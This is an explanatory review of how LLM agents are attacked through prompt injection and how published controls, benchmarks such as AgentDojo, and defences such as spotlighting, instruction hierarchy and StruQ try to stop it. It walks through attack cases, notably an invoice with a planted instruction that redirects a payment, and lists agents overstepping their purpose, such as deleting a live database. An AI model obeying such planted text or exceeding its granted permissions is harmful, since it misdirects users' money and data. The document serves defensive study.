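# Controls for LLM agents against prompt injection and misuse of autonomy: what is proposed and how well each is shown to work

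## Agents, prompt injection and what counts as a control

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task by calling tools, such as sending email, reading files or running code. Much of what it reads as it works comes from people its user doesn't know. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by using its permissions in ways its user did not want. Security bodies, companies and researchers have published long lists of controls against both dangers, and what each control can achieve depends on how agents work.

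### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called a harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and earlier exchanges stay in the prompt when the user writes again.

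The model acts by producing text that requests an action, such as opening a file or making a bank payment, and ordinary software carries it out. A check can therefore be placed between the request and the action. There is no such point on the input side, where the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page a tool has just fetched all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text.

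Developers try to mark the different parts of a prompt with labels. Codex gives each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and agents commonly have a further label for tool results, which tells the model to use the content but not follow instructions in it. But the labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by the label around it. Codex's prompt also describes its sandbox, the closed-off part of the computer where its commands run. The description tells the model about the limits, but the sandbox enforces them, whatever the model produces. The sandbox confines only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

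*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how well models keep instructions and data apart. As *ASIDE* (2025) describes the procedure, the tester takes an instruction paired with some data (the dataset has 9,160 pairs), inserts an unrelated instruction into one part or the other, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. Every model that Zverev and colleagues tested fell short of high separation. Rewording the prompt and training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful. They tested single exchanges, without tools, on models that newer ones have since replaced, so the scores are out of date. The measure is still instructive because it treats the separation as a matter of degree,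 which would be an unusual way to describe a boundary in most other software.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts these attacks by who writes the hostile text. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that compete with the developer's. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an incoming email, and the user is often the victim. The attacker may want to make the system unusable, make it act wrongly or extract private information.

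Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably, as Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, complained. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack that aims to get round the restrictions on a model's output, for example to obtain text that the developer trained the model to refuse. The harm in a jailbreak lies in the content, whereas an injection can cause an ordinary action, such as a bank transfer, that is harmful only because the wrong person asked for it. The two can overlap, since someone who plants text in a document can use jailbreaking techniques.

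Indirect prompt injection is the greater worry for agents, because an honest user has already given the agent permissions and the attacker only has to misuse them. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that OWASP, a software security non-profit, put agent goal hijacking first in its December 2025 list of risks for agents.

A user might ask an assistant with access to their email and bank account to pay an invoice attached to a supplier's message. The assistant opens the attachment, and the invoice's text enters the prompt like any other tool result. An attacker has planted an instruction in the invoice to send money to a different account. If the model follows it, the next tool call is a payment to the attacker, which looks to the bank like any other payment the customer has authorised.

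The case is awkward because the assistant cannot disregard the document, which contains the amount and account number the user wants it to act on. A false account number with no instruction attached is ordinary invoice fraud, which a control against planted instructions does not address.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (hostile code in web pages). In each of them, data and commands share a channel. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into the name field of a web form. If a program pastes the field into its query unchecked, the database runs the fragment along with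 the rest.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database a query with a placeholder for the user's input, such as a name, and the database parses it. The database then fills the placeholder with the input as a value, which cannot change the query because the query has already been parsed. Narisetty and colleagues draw the lesson that "detection lost and structure won", since programmers did not have to get better at recognising hostile input.

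That cure relies on a grammar, which lets a parser tell the command from the value. Natural language has no grammar that can reliably do this. "Pay 400 euros to the account below" is an instruction in a message from the user but information in an invoice. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. It has no separate parsing step, so data cannot be held back until the instructions have been parsed.

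David C instead compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges induces to act on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he regards an LLM as "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that the worst outcome is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools. An organisation that cannot bear the remaining risk should perhaps not use an LLM.

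David C writes only that prompt injection "may never" go away as SQL injection can, while Narisetty and colleagues hold that something outside the model must separate instructions from data because the model cannot enforce that separation itself. They cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, which show that the tested models did not keep the two apart, but not that no model could. *ASIDE* is an attempt to build the distinction into the model's architecture. However, a better score on a separation test would still not be the kind of guarantee a database gives.

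### Controls, and where they act

A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. A control catalogue is a published list of controls, usually accompanied by a list of risks. Each entry describes what a measure is intended to do, but finding out whether the measure does it requires a test or a record of use.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups controls by five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and execution, one agent and another, and the system and its environment. It classifies each attack by the boundary that fails first. David C groups controls by what the people responsible should do: learn about the problem, design for it, make attacks harder and monitor. Grouping controls by where they act is more useful for weighing evidence, because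 a trained model and a rule in a payment system fail in different ways and need different tests.

| Where the control acts | What it does | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in tool results | The model reads the planted passage and carries on with the user's request |
| Its input | A filter (a separate classifier or model) screens outside text, or markings set that text apart as data | The filter flags the invoice before the assistant reads it |
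| The plan | The system settles its steps before it reads untrusted text | The plan allows one payment, and the invoice cannot add a second |
| The tool call | Ordinary software permits or blocks each action by a rule | The payment tool refuses an account that is not on the list of suppliers |
| The computing environment | Isolation and narrow credentials cap the damage | The assistant can reach one account with a small balance |
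| The supervising person | Somebody approves, corrects or stops the agent | The user sees the payee and the amount before the money leaves |
| The organisation | Policies, staff training, logs and incident response surround the agent's use | Finance staff check payments against orders, and a named person can switch the assistant off |

The controls in the first two rows try to keep the agent from going wrong. Those from the tool call downward assume the agent may already have gone wrong and limit the consequences. NIST advises designers to do the same, because current mitigations do not stop every technique. A fixed plan falls between these two groups. It keeps the invoice from adding a step, but if the account number comes from the invoice, the attacker may still choose it.

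### Three numbers

Tests of controls usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. They also measure utility, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, separately without an attack and with planted text present.

Suppose a tester has 20 user tasks and 5 attacker goals. Without an attack, the agent completes 16 of the 20 tasks, so its utility is 80%. The tester then runs every combination of task and goal, 100 runs in all. In 50 runs the agent does only what the user asked, in 15 it also does what the attacker wanted, in another 15 it does only what the attacker wanted, and in 20 it does neither. The attack success rate is 30%. Utility under attack is 65% if the tester counts every completed user task, and 50% if the tester counts only those completed without a harmful side effect.

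Both conventions are in use. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a run towards utility under attack only if it has no adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* (2026) defines the measure as success on the user's task under injection and notes that its measures are not mutually exclusive. In the invoice case, an assistant that pays the supplier and then the attacker would fail by the first definition and pass by the second.

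The attack success rate varies in the same way. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tries seven attack templates on each pair of task and goal, and counts the attack as successful if any of them works. If each template worked in 10% of pairs, independently of the others, that rule would yield a rate of about 52%. Real templates tend to succeed on the same pairs, so the difference between the per-template rate and the combined rate would be smaller, but two papers that count successes differently can still report very different rates for the same agent. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and a utility of zero, so neither figure is very informative alone.

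### AgentDojo

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It simulates four workplaces, called suites, each with its own data, tools, user tasks and attacker goals. Every task is paired with every goal in the same suite, which gives the original paper's 629 security test cases. A later version, 1.2.1, has 949, with all the added cases in one suite, according to the count in *SecOPD*.

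| Suite | What the agent handles | User tasks (2024) | Attacker goals (2024) | Cases (2024) | Cases (v1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | Transfers, statements, bills | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
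| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The planted text sits where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an email or a file. The agent makes up to 18 tool calls to do its task, and ordinary code then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues used code instead of a second LLM to judge the results because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

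AgentDojo's first results are from 2024 models, all of which completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. The most effective single wording of the attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases overall. The rate was 92% in the Slack suite and 0% for one attacker goal in the travel suite that required two unrelated malicious actions. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo partly checks for this by also running the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests to see whether the agent can complete them.

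One task in AgentDojo's banking suite closely resembles the invoice case: a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents that the planted text in this task overwrote the bill's details, so no agent could have paid it correctly, however well it resisted the attack. Some of the utility that agents appear to lose under attack is therefore an artefact of the test. AgentDojo also confines each attack to a single session, so it doesn't cover text that is stored in an agent's memory and takes effect days later, which is the subject of *Bad Memory*. Its scores also depend on the choice of attack, so Debenedetti and colleagues designed it to let others add new ones.

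### Where protection should sit

People who accept all of this still disagree about where to put the protection. Some would put it in the model and its inputs, because every task passes through the model and one that resists injection protects them all, including those for which nobody thought to write a rule. Others, including David C and Narisetty and colleagues, would put it in ordinary software around the model, because the software's rules hold whatever the model has read. Still others would rely mainly on the people who supervise the agent, since often only the user knows whether a given payment is the one she wanted. The three groups disagree about whether tests with fixed attacks, written before the defence and not revised in response to it, predict protection against an attacker who adapts. They also disagree about how much each defence reduces the useful work an agent can do, what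 the recorded incidents show about controls in actual use, and whether an audit or a certificate shows that a control works or only that somebody has installed it.

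## What the published control catalogues ask for

Published control catalogues almost always combine measures to protect the model, measures to protect the software around it, and human supervision. They differ mainly in which kind comes first. Nearly all are voluntary guidance, although a customer or an auditor can require compliance.

### OWASP's two lists of risks

OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks, with measures against each risk. Hundreds of AI security experts developed the Top 10 for LLM Applications, according to OWASP (2026), which released the third version in August 2026. A vote among practitioners decides most of the ranking. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that for the new version OWASP also classified several thousand publicly recorded incidents, which count for a quarter of the result. These incidents are evidence of which risks do harm, but they don't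 test the measures OWASP recommends.

OWASP's list ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency third. Excessive agency is OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, rights or independence than its job requires. Lower entries include tampered models and training data, runaway computing costs, and misinformation, meaning wrong output that a person or another program then acts on.

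OWASP assumes that an attacker will eventually get past a model's own resistance to prompt injection. It therefore advises designers to limit what the model may do and where its output may go (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). OWASP still advises developers to sanitise input, but gives this lower priority than it used to, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security-testing firm Citadelo. Invicti quotes the list's closing advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP thus agrees with David C and with Narisetty and colleagues about which controls to prioritise. Its position reflects the considered opinion of many practitioners, which has some value but doesn't measure how well either approach works.

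Some of the list's measures are for agents that go wrong without an attacker. Citadelo reports that OWASP recommends hard spending caps to prevent runaway costs, along with "circuit breakers" that stop an agent from looping or from splitting one request into ever more operations. OWASP also recommends that a system separate producing a claim from acting on it, with a check in between, to guard against misinformation.

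OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, OWASP's LLM list now covers models that serve as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. Many incidents could belong to either list, so OWASP advises people to read both.

OWASP (2025) says the agentic list had more than 100 contributors, including researchers, companies that use agents and companies that sell technology. The review board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's co-lead, adds in his slides *Agentic Security* that the project consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Airbus and JPMorgan, among many others. He says the project chose entries by combining real incidents, published exploits and expert views,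 without a formula like the one OWASP later used for the LLM list.

The examples in this table come from his slides, and some of them are hypothetical.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Outside text changes what the agent is trying to do | An assistant asked to summarise an email thread also sends it outside the company |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | It deletes valid records as if they were old ones |
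| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | A powerful credential leaks to an agent meant to have few rights |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component alters the agent's behaviour | A third-party tool's output leads to actions nobody requested |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs unsafe code | It runs a script that it found on a web page |
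| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in storage affects later work | The agent gives wrong answers weeks after reading a hostile text |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | A fake agent joins a group and receives its instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through several agents | A false alarm leads security agents to shut down a healthy network |
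| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person believes the agent too readily | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment that the agent called safe |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose | A coding agent deletes a company's live database |

The agentic list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a software security company, explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes a little further than least privilege, because two agents with the same tools and data may still differ in how many steps they can take before anyone checks what they have done.

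Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, says that the lists have no legal force but that auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline.

Companies that sell security products are closely involved with OWASP. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors from the security industry and an expanded directory of security products. Some of the endorsements it published with the agentic list come from vendors, and one of them, HUMAN, used the occasion to promote its own product. This commercial interest doesn't obviously explain OWASP's advice. OWASP now puts taking tools and permissions away from an agent ahead of filtering, and a company can largely do that without buying anything.

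### OWASP's AI Exchange

OWASP's third catalogue, the AI Exchange, has an entry for each control instead of each risk, so it is closer to a strict control library. An entry in OWASP's *General controls* typically gives the control's name, description and objective, advice on implementation, and any points specific to AI. It also lists relevant existing standards and notes how far each one covers the control. For instance, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, fully covers the AI PROGRAM entry, so a company that already follows the standard can see that it has little left to do there.

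The Exchange begins with governance. AI PROGRAM calls for an inventory of the organisation's AI projects, named people responsible for them, and written limits, such as tiers of oversight and actions that no system may take by itself. These limits should also appear in "technical policy", so that software enforces them. SEC PROGRAM extends the organisation's existing security work to models, training data and prompts, and suggests decoys such as a fake data store to expose intruders. The Exchange covers technical measures separately, including a group of controls to limit unwanted behaviour.

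OWASP notes under SEC PROGRAM that older standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, focus on controls, while newer rules such as the EU's AI Act can focus more on outcomes. Under outcome-based rules, an organisation needs to show that it has reduced its risks enough, and a list of installed controls from any catalogue in this section will not show that.

### Singapore's framework

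GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, publishes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which contains a register of 46 risks. GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems* explains how to write a control for the register. The writer starts from a risk, works out how the failure would happen, and looks for a way to make it less likely or less damaging. Each control must state who does what and by when, address at least one listed risk, and be easy to check. GovTech also wants tools to go with the controls, because controls can be onerous for developers.

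The register can list a risk without a control. This lets GovTech record a risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce, and the development team must then decide whether to accept it. A catalogue organised by control could not include such a risk.

GovTech sorts controls into three levels. Teams must adopt Level 0 ("cardinal") controls without changes or waivers. They may sensibly adapt Level 1 controls to their own systems, and should consider Level 2 controls as good practice, especially for high-risk systems. GovTech offers all three levels as recommendations to help organisations get started, so the Level 0 requirement appears to bind only teams that have chosen to use the framework.

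### NIST's unfinished overlays and the national cyber agencies

NIST has been planning controls for agents since 2025 but has not yet issued a draft. The controls would build on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies already use. An overlay would adapt the catalogue to agents by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them.

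NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned overlays, which cover single-agent systems, multi-agent systems, generative assistants, predictive AI (models that forecast or classify) and the developers of AI systems. NIST put a concept paper out for comment in August 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, an early step towards a first public draft. That outline was still the only overlay text available when NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026.

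The October update changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to COSIS. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so anyone looking for the project's work will need to search for both names.

David C's blog post for the UK's NCSC offers advice to designers and is much shorter than a catalogue. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), a trade report on the NCSC's position, gives similar advice in slightly more detail. It lists identity checks, authorisation and data-loss prevention among the conventional controls to put around the model, and recommends structured prompts as a way to make attacks less likely but not impossible.

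### The controls that recur

The catalogues overlap considerably. In the table below, the LLM list column draws on Infosecurity Magazine, Citadelo and Respan, and the agentic list column draws on Sotiropoulos's summary of key mitigations. The AI Exchange column covers only its governance controls. A dash means these works describe no such measure, though the full catalogue may contain one.

| Control | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 | AI Exchange (governance) | Singapore's framework |
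|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating or limiting outside content | – | Validate outside data before it enters memory | – | Search through structured interfaces; favour verified sites |
| Filtering | Sanitise input, at lower priority | Sanitise prompts; use "intent firewalls" | – | Install guardrails that detect injection |
| Least privilege | Give agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and rights | Scope tools strictly; avoid open-ended ones | – | Restrict the resources an agent can reach |
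| Sandboxing | Restrict access to networks and internal services | Sandbox agents and third-party tools | – | – |
| Human approval | Confirm high-impact actions | Approve individual actions | Define tiers of oversight | Keep a person in the loop for high-stakes decisions |
| Agent identity | Run tools with the user's rights | Tie credentials to one workflow; have agents authenticate each other | – | – |
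| Logging and monitoring | – | Log everything with its origin; watch for unusual behaviour | Include AI in monitoring and incident response | Monitor continuously for anomalies |
| Adversarial testing | In separate OWASP guides | Stage regular attacks on one's own system | Run injection tests before deployment | – |

Human oversight is the only control in every column, but the agentic list gives more reason to doubt it than any other control. Sotiropoulos recommends that a person approve individual actions, and ASI09 is the risk that this person will believe whatever the agent reports. In his example, a poisoned entry in the agent's memory leads it to declare a supplier's payment compliant, and the finance worker approves the payment.

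Of everything in the table, the catalogues differ most on filtering. GovTech assigns its highest level to guardrails against injection from websites, so a team following its framework must include them. OWASP also includes them but would have designers start with what the agent can do.

The bodies that publish these catalogues are not very independent of one another, so a row with several entries does not mean that several bodies have independently confirmed the control. An official from NIST sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list, and the project consulted the NCSC and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with a catalogue of its own. Sotiropoulos also wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security, which he says is now part of a standard from the European body ETSI. Their agreement on a measure shows that the field has a consensus,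 but evidence that the consensus is right has to come from elsewhere.

### Three entries up close

GovTech uses RISK-034, its entry on prompt injection through malicious websites, as a worked example. The entry's two Level 0 controls are to search the web through a structured interface instead of scraping pages, and to install input guardrails that detect injection. A Level 1 control is to favour results from verified, high-quality sites. GovTech gives a brief reason for each control, such as that guardrails make an attack less likely to succeed.

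GovTech's entry on guardrails does not say how effective they are, cites no test and sets no minimum detection rate, so a team could install a filter that misses most attacks and still comply. GovTech warns that guardrails trained on past jailbreaks may not generalise to new attacks. It also tells teams to judge the risk that remains after all the controls are in place, but the entry gives them no basis for doing so. The rule that controls should be measurable doesn't help, because it concerns whether a team has implemented a control correctly, which for a filter is much easier to establish than whether it works.

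The protection that the other two controls give is also hard to quantify, because it depends on what the agent has to read for its task. A structured search interface still returns text that strangers wrote, and a reputable site may publish comments from anyone.

OWASP's entry on excessive agency is easier to check. Citadelo gives the example of a tool that summarises a user's email, and so only needs permission to read it. If the tool can also send email, it has excessive functionality. If it can send as any user, not just the one who asked, it has excessive permissions. If it sends without asking anyone, it has excessive autonomy. OWASP recommends removing the unneeded function, running the tool with the requesting user's rights, and having a person confirm high-impact actions. It also advises against open-ended tools, such as those that run any command they receive. Respan adds that privileged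 requests should pass through a policy engine, which is ordinary software that checks a request's arguments again when it is executed.

Neither Citadelo nor Respan reports a test result or a numerical threshold for any of these measures. That matters less for measures a reviewer can check by inspection. For example, a reviewer can look up whether the email tool has a send function, and if it has none, no planted text can make the tool send anything. Inspection works much less well for human approval, because a reviewer can confirm that the agent asks before it pays but cannot tell from the settings whether a busy person will notice the wrong account number. Removing functions also has limits. The invoice assistant from the previous section has to be able to make payments, so nobody can remove the function an attacker wants.

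The AI Exchange's SEC DEV PROGRAM, on secure software development, comes closest to naming a test. OWASP recommends that developers run security tests before deployment, including prompt injection "payloads" (prepared attack texts), and refers them to another part of the Exchange on testing. The entry sets no maximum attack success rate. Its only benchmark figures are for the share of program code that automated tests cover. The industry average was 43% in a 2023 survey, and a common recommendation is 80%. That is sensible advice about software quality, but an organisation could reach 80% with an agent that obeys every instruction it reads, because code coverage does not measure the model's behaviour.

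Leaving out pass marks is defensible, because the right mark depends on what the agent can do. An attack success rate of 1% might be tolerable in an assistant that can only draft text for its user but unacceptable in one that moves money. Attacks also change faster than OWASP revises its lists, so OWASP puts test methods in a separate AI Testing Guide and GenAI Red Teaming Guide, as Respan explains. Respan also notes that a tester can't learn from either guide which of the ten LLM risks they can test in a given application. Some risks show up in conversation with the agent, while tampering with a model or its training data may be visible only to someone with access to the systems that built it. Respan advises reporting an untested category as untested and never counting it as a pass. Respan sells such tests and so benefits from demand for them, but the advice is sound whoever does the testing.

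### What catalogues are good for

The catalogues' publishers mostly do not claim to have measured what each control achieves. The benefit they stress most is a common vocabulary. Michael Bargury, who sat on the review board for the agentic list and runs technology at the security company Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement that the list "creates a shared language of the major risks". A bank, its software supplier and its auditor can all refer to ASI03 and mean the same thing, which is useful in a field whose basic terms people still mix up. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario note in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that Microsoft and NVIDIA have cited the project's earlier documents in their own guidance.

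According to Invicti, an appendix to OWASP's 2026 LLM list matches the list's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, a public framework of threats to AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. A company that already organises its security around one of these frameworks can look up the corresponding entry. The matches show which entries concern the same risk, but not whether the controls under them reduce it.

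The stronger argument for a list like OWASP's is its coverage. Keren Katz, who co-led the agentic list, says in the same announcement that companies often do not realise agents are running on their systems, and that the information about attacks on agents is overwhelming. A list gives such a company somewhere to start. Experienced teams can also use it to remember dangers that the usual tests miss, such as the slow-acting poisoned memory of ASI06, which AgentDojo does not cover. If OWASP listed only risks with a tested control, it would have to drop some that are serious precisely because nobody has worked out how to test for them. The same reasoning supports GovTech's decision to list risks that have no control.

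Buyers can also use the catalogues to question suppliers. Respan reports that OWASP's documents appear in procurement questionnaires, audit findings and companies' internal standards. A customer who cannot test a supplier's agent by attacking it can still ask whether the agent's tools run with the user's rights, and the supplier has to give an answer that someone could check later. LLM06 meant excessive agency in OWASP's 2025 list but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 list, so a contract that cites the number without the year may now require the wrong control.

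How much the buyer learns depends on the control. A truthful "yes" fully answers the question of whether an agent can send email. But if the question is about guardrails, the buyer learns only that the supplier has installed a filter. The buyer would still need to know how many attacks the filter stops, who chose those attacks, and whether those people had seen the filter first.

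## The case for making the model and its inputs resist injection

Much of the appeal of putting protection in the model and its inputs is that a company can add a filter to its agent, or switch to a model trained to resist injection, without changing the rest of the system. One developer's training run can protect every application built on the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* that this would be "the cleanest solution" if it worked well. They argue that redesigning the software around the model takes each developer considerable effort and suits only some tasks.

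A rule in ordinary software also can't judge meaning. It can check an account number against a list, but it can't tell whether a sentence in an invoice states normal payment terms or tries to redirect the assistant. A language model receives both the invoice and the user's request, so it at least has the information to judge. A defence of this kind doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful. If it cuts an attack's success rate from 40% to 2%, it removes 95% of the harm from that attack, provided the attacker doesn't change the attack.

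### Marking outside text in the prompt

The easiest measures to adopt change only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes altering outside text to give the model a continuous signal of where the text came from. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text. The simplest version, delimiting, puts a special symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that even a fragment from the middle of a long document is marked. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, producing a string of characters that people can't read but a capable model can decode.

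In the invoice case, the harness would mark or encode the supplier's attachment before adding it to the prompt. The planted payment request would then look different from the user's words. The assistant would still have to recover the amount and account number exactly, which is a reason to be careful with encoding.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft ran their own tests on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing the same attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, while delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate from around 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, whereas GPT-4 performed well. The team therefore recommended datamarking in general and encoding only for the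 most capable models. These results are mostly of historical interest because they come from 2023 models that had no tools to misuse.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of spotlighting that Google tried on Gemini. The system inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of each email. Google's researchers found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases, which made the model less likely to recognise them as commands. If they are right, the markers do less to help the model identify who wrote the text than spotlighting's designers expected, and the protection may not extend to every kind of text.

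Another prompt-level measure repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Researchers sometimes call it the sandwich defence because, as *PISmith* (2026) explains, the untrusted text sits between two copies of the request. Once the assistant had opened the invoice, the harness would repeat the user's request, so that the last instruction in the prompt was the user's.

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested repetition on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. They used four fixed attacks and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of them worked. Repetition lowered the attack success rate from 54.5% to 29.9% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 64.3% to 76.4%. Delimiters lowered the attack success rate only to 51.5%. Repetition adds almost no overhead, so it seems worth including, but attackers still succeeded in about three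 cases out of ten.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

A prompt can ask a model to disregard part of its input, but the model may give that request no more weight than any other text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compare this to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. They propose training the model to rank instructions by source: the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. If it conflicts with them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

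Each case needs its own training examples. To teach the model to follow instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

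For indirect injection, Wallace and colleagues trained one model to plant instructions in web search results and rewarded it when the target model was confused. They then trained the target model to answer as it would have without the planted instructions. This treats every instruction in a tool result as hostile, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

The invoice assistant would rank the user's request to pay above anything in the attachment. It would use the invoice only for the details of the payment the user had already ordered, and would give the invoice's own demand for payment no authority. A planted instruction to pay someone else conflicts with the user's request, so the assistant should ignore it.

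OpenAI ran the tests itself, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using attacks from public datasets and attacks it had generated. Resistance improved by up to 63% overall, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the team had kept out of the training data. These included injection through tools other than a web browser. Training the model worked much better than describing the hierarchy in the system message. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the team expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

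Researchers have made the ranking finer since 2024. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and penalizes more serious violations more heavily during training. For example, a tool result that overrides a platform's safety rules counts as a worse violation than a conflict lower in the ranking.

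### StruQ: a separate channel for data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to SQL injection and proposes the equivalent fix, an LLM interface that takes instructions and data as separate inputs. The first of its two components is a front end, made of ordinary software, that joins the inputs using reserved special tokens. It also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so that an outsider cannot forge the boundary between instructions and data.

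The second component is a model trained to respect the boundary between instructions and data. The researchers left half of a standard set of training examples unchanged. In the other half, they inserted an instruction from another example into the data part of each example that had one, sometimes formatting it as the start of a new exchange. The correct answer in these examples responded only to the original instruction, so the model learned not to respond to instructions in the data channel.

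An assistant built this way would receive the user's request in one channel and the invoice in the other. The front end would guarantee that the invoice could not contain a genuine end-of-data token. Only this part of the design offers anything like the assurance of a parameterised query. Whether the assistant then ignored the planted instruction would depend on what it had learned from its training examples, and that learned behaviour may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

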